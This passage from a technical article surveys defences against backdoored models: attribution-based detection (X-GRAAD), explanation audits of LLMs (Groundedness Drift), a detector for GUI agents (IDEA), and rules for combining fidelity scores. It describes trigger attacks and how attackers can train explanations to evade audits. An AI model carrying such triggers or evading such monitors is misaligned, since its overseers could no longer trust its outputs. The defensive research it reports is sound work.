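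Das and colleagues test three attacks. BadNets inserts rare words such as "cf" into the training texts, RIPPLES strengthens such a backdoor so that later training is less likely to remove it, and LWS learns which words to substitute for others. The researchers compare X-GRAAD with five defences, including ONION, which deletes words that make a text improbable, and PURE, which removes parts of the attention mechanism and retrains the model. The table shows their results on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, averaged over the three attacks.

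| Model | Attack success, ONION | Attack success, PURE | Attack success, X-GRAAD | Clean accuracy, X-GRAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.920 |
| DistilBERT | 0.175 | 0.766 | 0.017 | 0.895 |
| ALBERT | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.879 |

Ordinary retraining on clean data left the attack success rate at 0.989 or higher in eight of the nine SST-2 settings. X-GRAAD's worst result on SST-2 was against LWS on ALBERT, with an attack success rate of 0.201 and a clean accuracy of 0.815, and both ONION and PURE did better there. How much accuracy X-GRAAD loses compared with the other defences is hard to judge, because ONION and RAP, another defence, have clean accuracies that are identical to three decimals in all nine settings, as if both figures came from the model without a defence.

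Das and colleagues report no detection rate or AUROC. But X-GRAAD changes only the texts it flags, so a fall in attack success gives a minimum detection rate, as it did for Jiang and Li's defence. In a clean-label test on BERT, attack success fell from 1.0 to 0.012, so X-GRAAD must have flagged at least 98.8% of the triggered texts, at an expected false positive rate of about 5%. This is also indirect evidence that the attributions are faithful, because if garbling the highest-scoring token stops the attack on almost every text, that token was usually necessary for the target label.

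X-GRAAD also worked on trigger phrases, although $\psi$ depends on a single token. With "james bond" as the trigger, attack success fell from 0.83 to 0.022. In the example Das and colleagues show, "bond" has the dominant score, 33.01, so the model apparently relied mainly on that word. They didn't test triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, which may not contain a dominant word.

X-GRAAD did less well on two other models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, where it beat the best competing defence in 11 of 18 settings. Against BadNets attacks on DeBERTa with news articles, it left the attack success rate at 0.485, while ONION reduced it to 0.039.

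### Reasons written by the model

A written rationale is text that the model itself generates when a user asks for its reason, unlike an attribution, which an explainer computes. It has no scores for individual features and can omit the ones that determined the label. The training that installs a backdoor can also change what the model writes. But a defender can collect rationales without access to weights, gradients or probabilities.

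Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a language model for a label and a one-sentence summary, and measure how far the summary departs from the input. They call this *Groundedness Drift*:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{lex},\, G_{tfidf}\}$$

$G_{lex}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. $G_{tfidf}$ is the similarity between the summary and the closest clause of the input, with more weight on rarer words. For the review "The acting is wooden and the plot drags", a summary that mentions wooden acting and a plot that drags has a drift of 0, while "a joyful, moving triumph" has a drift of 1. But "lifeless performances", a reasonable paraphrase, also has a drift of 1. Drift doesn't measure whether the summary explains the prediction, so a summary that quotes the review has a drift of 0 even if a trigger determined the label.

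The defender sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, using 256 clean examples and aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. Liu and Zou poisoned two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four attacks. BadNets and EP insert rare tokens, AddSent inserts a fixed sentence, and SOS hides several trigger words in a natural-looking one. The baselines include ONION, BBCaL, which checks how consistent the label remains when the text changes, and CoS, which checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. Averaging Liu and Zou's AUROCs for Qwen over the four attacks gives these figures:

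| Dataset | Groundedness Drift | ONION | BBCaL | CoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| TREC (types of question) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The measured false positive rate of Groundedness Drift never exceeded 3.7%. Its weakest result was for SOS triggers in AG News on Qwen, where its AUROC was 0.749 and half of the triggered articles both received the target label and passed the audit. The AUROC for the same attack on Mistral was 0.996, so the failure depended on how each model wrote its summaries. In one training run, averaging the drift of five Qwen summaries gave an AUROC of 0.898 on this attack, but the false positive rate was 7% and the method needed five times as many queries.

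BBCaL's scores, as Liu and Zou adapted them, carried information about the trigger in this test despite an AUROC of 0.15. They wrongly ranked triggered articles below clean ones 85% of the time, so reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.85, which is better than ONION's.

Part of Groundedness Drift's success could also come from detecting malformed answers. Liu and Zou give a high drift score to any answer that lacks a valid label or doesn't follow the required format. If triggers often cause a poisoned model to give such answers, the audit would be detecting bad formatting instead of ungrounded reasons. Liu and Zou don't say how often this happened in the main tests.

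### Quotes, and attackers who train the explanation

An attacker who knows about the audit can train the model to write summaries that match the input. Liu and Zou tested this on AG News with Qwen, and the AUROC of Groundedness Drift fell to between 0.365 and 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. They therefore propose a second stage, *Unsupported Groundedness*, for inputs that pass the first. The model must quote up to two passages that support its label. It then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and up to five parts of the text, such as the title and the opening sentence. The input is more suspicious if the quotes alone produce a different label, if deleting them leaves the label unchanged, or if many of the parts produce a different label.

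The first two checks resemble the retention and removal drops, but Unsupported Groundedness uses them in the opposite way from ES. ES treats an input as suspicious if a small set of features is both necessary and sufficient, whereas Unsupported Groundedness treats it as suspicious if the quoted passages are neither, because the model's stated reason then doesn't account for its label.

| Input | Label from quotes alone | Label without quotes | Failed checks |
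|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, quotes omit the trigger | Changes | Stays | 2 |
| Triggered, quotes contain the trigger | Stays | Changes | 0 |
| Clean, evidence throughout the text | Stays | Stays | 1 |

If the quotes contain the trigger, the backdoored article looks less suspicious than the clean one on these two checks. Classifying the parts separately can still expose the backdoored article, since most parts don't contain the trigger and should receive the article's true label.

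The second stage raised the AUROC to between 0.630 and 0.670. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean articles, 46% to 63% of triggered articles still received the target label without being flagged. In a further analysis, attacks also succeeded on at least half of the articles with valid quotes, so bad formatting was not the whole explanation. The method can require 12 queries for one input, and it relies on the compromised model to check its own reasons. Liu and Zou describe explanations as "traces, not certificates" and recommend using the second stage to select inputs for human review.

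### Testing which part of a screen controls a click

Some agents operate a phone or computer by receiving a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings", and returning an action, usually a click at a particular position. If such an agent has a backdoor, a small icon on the screen can make it click somewhere else. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The detector requires the model's weights and a set of clean steps, and uses the agent's *decision state*, the 2,048 numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action.

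1. **Gate.** IDEA measures how far the decision state lies from the average clean state, in units that account for the normal variation (the Mahalanobis distance). About 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones are unusual enough to pass on to the other tests.
2. **Evidence.** An attribution and a list of screen elements supply up to four candidate regions. IDEA blurs each region separately and records the largest resulting change in the decision state, $E_{max}$.
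3. **Instruction.** IDEA replaces the instruction with up to four others that name different visible elements, and takes the median change in the decision state, $S_{int}$. In a clean agent this change should be large, because the instruction determines the action.
4. **Comparison.** Both changes tend to be larger for unusual screens, so IDEA compares them with clean steps that are equally far from the average. It expresses the excess evidence $u$ and the shortfall in the instruction's effect $v$ in standard deviations, and combines them:

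$$\rho = \sqrt{\max(u,0)^2 + \max(v,0)^2}$$

In one triggered step, $u$ was 1.35 and $v$ was 3.63, so $\rho$ was 3.87. If $u$ is 5 and $v$ is −2, $\rho$ is 5, because a normal value for one can't cancel an abnormal value for the other.

IDEA goes further than X-GRAAD in testing what controls the model. It uses attribution only to help select regions, then computes the evidence score by changing them. But IDEA measures how far the decision state moves, and a large movement needn't change the action. Kou and colleagues prove, under two assumptions about how a trigger works, that a successful one has the expected effects on action probabilities, and they treat the link to the decision state as an empirical question. The blur is also mild, with a width of three pixels, so a large icon remains recognisable and could still trigger the backdoor. IDEA never runs the model on the suspicious region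 alone, so it has no counterpart to the retention drop.

Kou and colleagues trained five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images and text. *Patch* uses an icon in a fixed corner as its trigger, and *Popup* uses a banner. *Grounding* places the icon at random and makes the agent click it. *Adaptive-Blend* spreads a faint pattern over the whole screen, and *TypeText* makes the agent type the attacker's text. The table gives IDEA's AUROC and the share of successful attacks that each score detected at a target false positive rate of 1%.

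| Trigger | IDEA | Distance alone | $u$ alone | $v$ alone | AUROC of IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Popup | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grounding | 0.962 | 0.532 | 0.435 | 0.965 | 0.991 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.949 | 0.178 | 0.990 |
| TypeText | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The distance used for the gate alone detects three of the triggers almost perfectly. IDEA's main advantage is on Grounding, where replacing the instruction moves the decision state much less than it should. On Adaptive-Blend, the agent still follows new instructions because Kou and colleagues trained it to, so only the evidence score is abnormal.

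The region that IDEA returns with an alarm often helps locate the trigger but rarely matches it exactly. The region's centre lay inside the trigger for 86% to 99% of correct alarms on Patch, Popup and Grounding, but for only 49% on TypeText. On Popup, the region never overlapped the banner by more than half, even though its centre was almost always inside the banner.

### How much of the AUROC comes from the gate

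Clean steps that don't pass the gate receive the lowest possible score, so the AUROC largely reflects the gate, as Kou and colleagues warn. If every triggered step and 5% of clean steps passed, random scores after the gate would give an AUROC of 0.95 + 0.05/2, or 0.975. The 0.990 on Adaptive-Blend is therefore less impressive than it appears, and it is slightly below the 0.995 for the distance alone. Among steps that pass the gate, IDEA's AUROC is between 0.967 and 1.000, while the distance alone falls to 0.791 on Grounding, so the later tests add information there.

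IDEA's measured false positive rate averaged between 0.6% and 0.8% over 20 ways of dividing the data, below the 1% target, but the worst division had 7 false alarms in 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. False alarms occur only on unusual screens. A clean step that passes the gate has a 12.5% to 16.5% chance of causing one, so an agent that often meets unusual screens could have many more. Kou and colleagues tried six harmless changes, including added noise, inverted colours and a banner, and the false positive rate stayed below 1%. But none of the changes increased the share of steps that passed the gate, so they were a weak test of this risk.

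Kou and colleagues chose the formula for $\rho$ after seeing results on the same five triggers, so the main comparison isn't fully independent of the design. They then tested the formula, unchanged, on two new models. On one with a different full-screen pattern, IDEA detected 97.5% of attacks, the distance alone detected 99.8%, and an earlier version of IDEA, which used the ratio of the two changes, detected only 22.8%. On a larger model with the Grounding trigger, IDEA detected 88.3%, the distance alone 30.1%, and the earlier version 94.8%. IDEA wasn't the best score on either model, but it was the only one that worked well on both.

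### Few clean steps

IDEA's detection rate depends on how many clean steps are available to fit its comparison and set its thresholds.

| Clean steps | Target false positive rate | Detected, Grounding | Detected, Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 1% | 0.962 | 0.898 |
| 400 | 1% | 0.952 | 0.883 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.715 |
| 100 | about 2% | 0.869 | 0.782 |

At 200 steps, IDEA does worse on Adaptive-Blend than the distance alone, which detects 84.5%. Kou and colleagues attribute the decline to an unstable estimate of how clean steps behave. The threshold may also contribute. Half of the steps are available for setting it, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% with 100 scores requires setting the threshold at the highest score, as Jiang and Li do for ES. A single unusual clean step can therefore raise the threshold enough that many attacks are missed.

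With 100 steps, only 50 scores remain, and even using the highest as the threshold can guarantee no better than 1/51, or about 2%. The highest of 50 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 100, which may be why detection on Adaptive-Blend rises again in the last row. A stricter target causes a similar problem. With all the clean steps and a target of 0.5%, the threshold depends on one or two clean steps that passed the gate, so IDEA detects only 70.2% of attacks on Grounding and 56.9% on Adaptive-Blend.

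## Rules for merging two measures into one score

A detector that computes a removal drop and a retention drop still needs a rule to combine them into one decision. Jiang and Li subtract one from the other, while Downer and colleagues set a threshold for each of seven metrics and count votes. One way to compare such rules is to plot each input with its removal drop on the horizontal axis and its retention drop on the vertical axis. A triggered input whose mask contains exactly the trigger lies near (1, 0). An input whose prediction barely changes under either alteration lies near (0, 0).

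### Which inputs get the same score

Each rule draws its own lines through points that it treats as equally suspicious.

| Rule | Points with equal scores | Example of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, $\mathrm{Fid}^+ - \mathrm{Fid}^-$ | Straight lines with a slope of 1 | (0.25, 0.20) and (0.80, 0.75) |
| Weighted difference, $a\,\mathrm{Fid}^+ - b\,\mathrm{Fid}^-$ | Straight lines with a slope of $a/b$ | (0.25, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.70), if $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ |
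| Harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-$ | Curves, steep at low removal drops and flatter at high ones | (0.25, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.48) |
| One vote for a removal drop above 0.5, one for a retention drop below 0.1 | Rectangles | (0.55, 0.09) and (0.95, 0.00) |

The plain difference gives the same score to two very different inputs. At (0.25, 0.20) the prediction mostly survives both alterations, and at (0.80, 0.75) it survives neither. The two-feature models are the extreme case. With one feature in the mask, the point is (0, 0) if either feature is enough and (1, 1) if the model needs both. The difference is 0 for both models, and so is the harmonic mean, because one of its two terms is zero in each case. Under the voting rule, each model gets one vote.

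A weighted difference separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) only if its weights are unequal. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, their scores are 0 and 1. These weights help when the mask catches part of a trigger that works only when complete, because the input then lies near (1, 1). They make detection worse when part of the trigger is enough, because the input then lies near (0, 0). Swapping the weights has the opposite effect, so the choice depends on what kind of trigger the attacker used.

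### The characterization score

Amara and colleagues introduced the weighted harmonic mean as the *characterization score* in *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing graph explainers:

$$C = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

*The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) uses the same formula with weights that add up to 1. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) compares the score to F1, another harmonic mean.

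The plain difference is closely related to this score. The ordinary average of $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-$ is $(1 + \mathrm{ES})/2$, so ranking inputs by ES is the same as ranking them by that average. The harmonic mean combines the same two numbers but is low whenever either of them is low. With equal weights, the four invented inputs get these scores:

| Input | Removal drop | Retention drop | Difference | Harmonic mean |
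|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: triggered, trigger fully in the mask | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| B: clean, spread evidence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| C: clean, one decisive motif | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| D: triggered, trigger partly in the mask | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The difference barely separates B from D. The harmonic mean separates them clearly, but it gives D, the triggered input, the lowest score of the four. This order is right for grading explainers, because D's mask misses part of the trigger and is a poor explanation, but a detector needs the opposite order.

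At D's position, the retention drop barely affects the harmonic mean. A small rise in the removal drop changes the score about 390 times as much as an equal fall in the retention drop. Changing the weights doesn't easily fix this. D still has the lowest score when the removal drop has only a tenth of the total weight, and it scores higher than B only when that share falls below about 1.5%.

The retention drop alone would catch D. It is 0.01 for both triggered inputs and 0.02 and 0.20 for the clean ones, so flagging every input at or below 0.01 separates the two groups. However, the margin between C and D is only 0.01, and this rule would flag any input whose mask contained the whole graph. A weighted difference can also separate the groups, but only if the retention drop counts more than 70 times as much as the removal drop.

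Mistakes in computing the characterization score are also harder to notice than mistakes in computing ES. *Quantifying Explanation Quality* describes $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ both as the effect of removing important nodes and as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, which is what the retention drop measures. If a defender accidentally swapped the two drops, A's ES would become −0.87, an obvious sign of the error, but its characterization score would become 0.02, which looks like an ordinary low score.

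### One abnormal measure or two

With voting thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, A and C get two votes, D gets one and B gets none. A rule that requires both votes misses D, and a rule that requires only one vote flags D along with C.

The number of votes required also determines how strict each threshold must be. Suppose the two measures were independent on clean inputs and the defender wanted a false positive rate of 2%. Each measure could then flag about 1% of clean inputs if one vote is enough, or about 14% if both are required, since 0.14 × 0.14 is about 0.02. In practice, the removal and retention drops are computed from the same mask and original prediction, so they aren't independent, and the defender has to measure the combined rate on clean data.

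A vote ignores how far a measure lies beyond its threshold. IDEA's score $\rho$ takes that distance into account, but an abnormal value of either the excess evidence $u$ or the instruction's shortfall $v$ can still trigger an alarm on its own. Kou and colleagues compared several ways of combining $u$ and $v$ at a target false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

| Rule | Grounding | Adaptive-Blend | Average of five triggers |
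|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $u + v$ | 0.967 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Ratio of the two raw effects | 0.950 | 0.513 | 0.893 |
| Larger of $u$ and $v$ | 0.962 | 0.895 | 0.971 |
| $\rho = \sqrt{\max(u,0)^2 + \max(v,0)^2}$ | 0.962 | 0.898 | 0.972 |

The sum fails on Adaptive-Blend because $v$ is usually negative there and cancels part of $u$. Using the larger of the two works almost as well as $\rho$, so at this target the gain comes from preventing cancellation, not from the exact formula. (At a target of 0.5%, $\rho$ has a clearer lead, 0.844 against 0.803.)

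ES allows the same cancellation. D's low retention drop is consistent with a trigger, but its low removal drop reduces the difference to 0.04. Kou and colleagues' result does not show that a rule that flags an input on either measure would work on graphs, because they used two different measures and a low retention drop is common among clean inputs like C.

### The best rule when both distributions are known

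A defender who knew how clean and triggered inputs were distributed over the plane would not have to choose among these formulas. For a point $z$, the *likelihood ratio* is

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

where $p_1$ is the density of triggered inputs at that point and $p_0$ the density of clean ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, establishes that flagging the inputs with the highest ratios detects the most triggers for any given false positive rate.

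Take a hypothetical case with three regions:

| Region | Share of triggered inputs | Share of clean inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High removal drop, low retention drop | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Low removal drop, low retention drop | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Everywhere else | 10% | 88% | 0.11 |

A defender who can accept a false positive rate of 2% should flag only the region with a ratio of 30, which detects 60% of triggers. At a rate of 12%, the defender can also flag the region with a ratio of 3, which contains inputs like D, and detect 90% of triggers. No threshold on the plain difference selects exactly those two regions, because inputs whose drops are both low have about the same difference as inputs whose drops are both high.

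Even the best rule makes errors if the distributions overlap. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, express the lowest achievable error in terms of the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single observation, the average of the false-alarm and miss rates can't be lower than half of 1 minus that distance. In the example, the distance is 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78, so the limit is 0.11. Flagging the two regions reaches this limit, with 12% false alarms and 10% misses.

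*BaDExpert* (2023) applies the idea to image classifiers. It uses the ratio of two models' confidences in the predicted label, where one model is meant to represent clean behaviour and the other the backdoor. The ratio is optimal only if both models' confidences are accurate probabilities for their own kind of input. In one test on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 0.997.

### When equal weights are right

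The likelihood ratio becomes a weighted difference if both kinds of input follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $z$ be the pair $(\mathrm{Fid}^+, \mathrm{Fid}^-)$, with mean $\mu_1$ for triggered inputs and $\mu_0$ for clean ones. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\Lambda(z) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

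Multiplying this out gives the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is linear in $z$:

$$\log\Lambda(z) = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{constant}$$

The best weights are therefore $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. If the covariances differ, the squared terms don't cancel and the best boundary is curved.

Suppose that triggers raise the average removal drop by $d_+$ and lower the average retention drop by $d_-$, and that the two drops have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $r$. The best weights are then in the proportion

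$$a : b = (d_+ + r\,d_-) : (d_- + r\,d_+)$$

They are equal if triggers shift both drops by the same amount. They also become nearly equal as $r$ approaches 1, no matter how much the shifts differ. The table below assumes shifts of 0.4 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Correlation | Best weights | AUROC, removal drop alone | AUROC, plain difference | AUROC, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
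| 0 | 4 : 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 : 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 : 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the two measures are uncorrelated, their plain difference does worse than the removal drop alone, because it gives the weak, noisy measure as much weight as the strong one. The plain difference is close to the best possible rule when the correlation is high.

Both drops start from the original prediction, so an error in it is one source of correlation between them. If the model's probability for the whole graph is too high by 0.1, the error cancels out of the plain difference but raises a weighted difference with weights of 4 and 1 by 0.3. This cancellation is the best argument for Jiang and Li's choice of equal weights, but it matters only if the original prediction varies a lot. In A to D, the whole-graph probability varies by 0.08, while the probability without the mask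 varies by 0.83.

Subtraction also removes any error that both altered graphs share, such as a general loss of confidence on incomplete graphs. One result from Zheng and colleagues fits this explanation. On Tree-Grid with a GCN, the rank correlation with the damage to the mask was 0.095 for the removal drop (ideally −1) and 0.457 for the retention drop (ideally +1). For the difference it was −0.781, fairly close to the ideal of −1. But on Tree-Cycles, both drops correlated with the damage in the wrong direction (0.229 and −0.210), and so did their difference (0.105).

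The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful. If some triggered inputs resemble A and others resemble D, they form two separate groups, and no single straight line works for both.

### Scoring with clean data only

In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger and can estimate only $p_0$, the distribution of clean inputs. The best weights depend on how triggers shift the two drops, so clean data alone can't determine them.

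A rule chosen from known attacks can fail badly on a new trigger. Kou and colleagues left out each of their five triggers in turn. When they left out Grounding, $u$ alone did best on the remaining four, and when they left out Adaptive-Blend, the sum did best. Each rule then missed more than half of the attacks that used the omitted trigger.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible inputs is infinite, any detector that knows only the clean distribution will do no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and backdoor. The theorem concerns deciding whether an attacker poisoned a training set, and it holds however many extra clean samples the defender collects. It describes the worst case, and they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. But a detector that works must assume something about the attack, even if only implicitly.

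*One-class* methods make weaker assumptions and measure only how unusual an input is. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which IDEA uses for its gate, can do this for the two drops:

$$m(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the clean inputs, so points with equal scores lie on ellipses around the clean average. Suppose clean inputs have an average removal drop of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an average retention drop of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the two drops are uncorrelated. The table adds a fifth input, E, a clean graph for which the explainer chose irrelevant edges. The one-sided distance counts only unusually high removal drops and unusually low retention drops, in the same way as $\rho$.

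| Input | Removal drop | Retention drop | Mahalanobis distance | One-sided distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, triggered | 0.88 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B, clean | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C, clean | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| D, triggered | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| E, clean | 0.05 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Both distances rank D well above B, unlike the difference and the harmonic mean. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't separate D from E because it doesn't account for the direction of a deviation. The one-sided distance does, but it assumes that triggers raise the removal drop or lower the retention drop. Neither distance ranks D above C, since a clean graph with one decisive motif is unusual in this population.

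The same limit applies to distances computed from a network's internal activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, warn that attackers can make triggered inputs produce normal-looking activations. Their alternative needs the model's weights and a small trusted set of clean examples. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss varies on the new input and on each trusted example. If two losses rise and fall together, the predictions depend on the same weights. A weak correlation with the trusted set suggests that the model is using a different mechanism for the new input.

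This method also needs a rule to merge its many correlations into one score. Keenan and colleagues normally average them, but for images they average within each class and take the highest class average, because a clean picture of a cat should resemble the trusted pictures of cats but not necessarily those of trucks. On language models, the method's AUROC was consistently above 0.98, including on models that attackers had altered to defeat activation-based detectors.

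Choosing a threshold on clean data can set the false positive rate of any of these scores. Jiang and Li, for example, use the highest clean ES as their threshold. *RPP* (2026), a method for finding poisoned samples, bounds the false positive rate by $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen level and $n$ is the number of clean samples. With a level of 5% and 99 samples, the bound is 6%. *RPP* states this bound for a given set of clean samples, but the standard argument supports it only on average over such sets. Neither version of the bound limits how many triggers the detector misses.

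*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a way to clean a training set of image-caption pairs without known attack examples. The first stage looks for pairs that are almost certainly poisoned, and the second compares the uncertain pairs with them. With a poisoned reference set, the conformal guarantee applies to the share of poisoned pairs that the method wrongly treats as different from the reference, provided those pairs are exchangeable with the reference pairs. They may not be, because the first stage picks the most obvious cases. A run-time detector that has no attack examples yet can't use this approach.

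### Precision when triggers are rare

Suppose that 1% of inputs contain a trigger and a detector flags 90% of them. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 triggered ones. The number of false alarms among the 9,900 clean inputs then determines the precision:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 2,475 | 3.5% |
| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
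| 0.9% | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A single metric in Downer and colleagues' vote has a false positive rate of about 25%. Even at a false positive rate of 2%, more than two thirds of the alarms are false.

At this share of triggers, many of the alarms from published detectors would be false. The vote that requires three metrics would have a precision of about 5% on random graph triggers. IDEA's precision on Grounding attacks would be about 55% at a false positive rate of 0.8%, and about 11% if only one step in a thousand contained a trigger.

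When triggers are rare, the best way to merge two measures stays the same, and only the threshold has to change. The odds that an input is triggered equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a lower share of triggered inputs reduces the odds for every input by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. If 1% of inputs are triggered, the odds start at 1 to 99, and an input needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be as likely triggered as clean. Setting such a strict threshold takes many clean inputs. Guaranteeing an average false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999, even with the threshold at the highest score among them.

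Many models that a defender checks will have no backdoor, so every alarm on them will be false. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, which leaves their false positive rate on clean models unmeasured.
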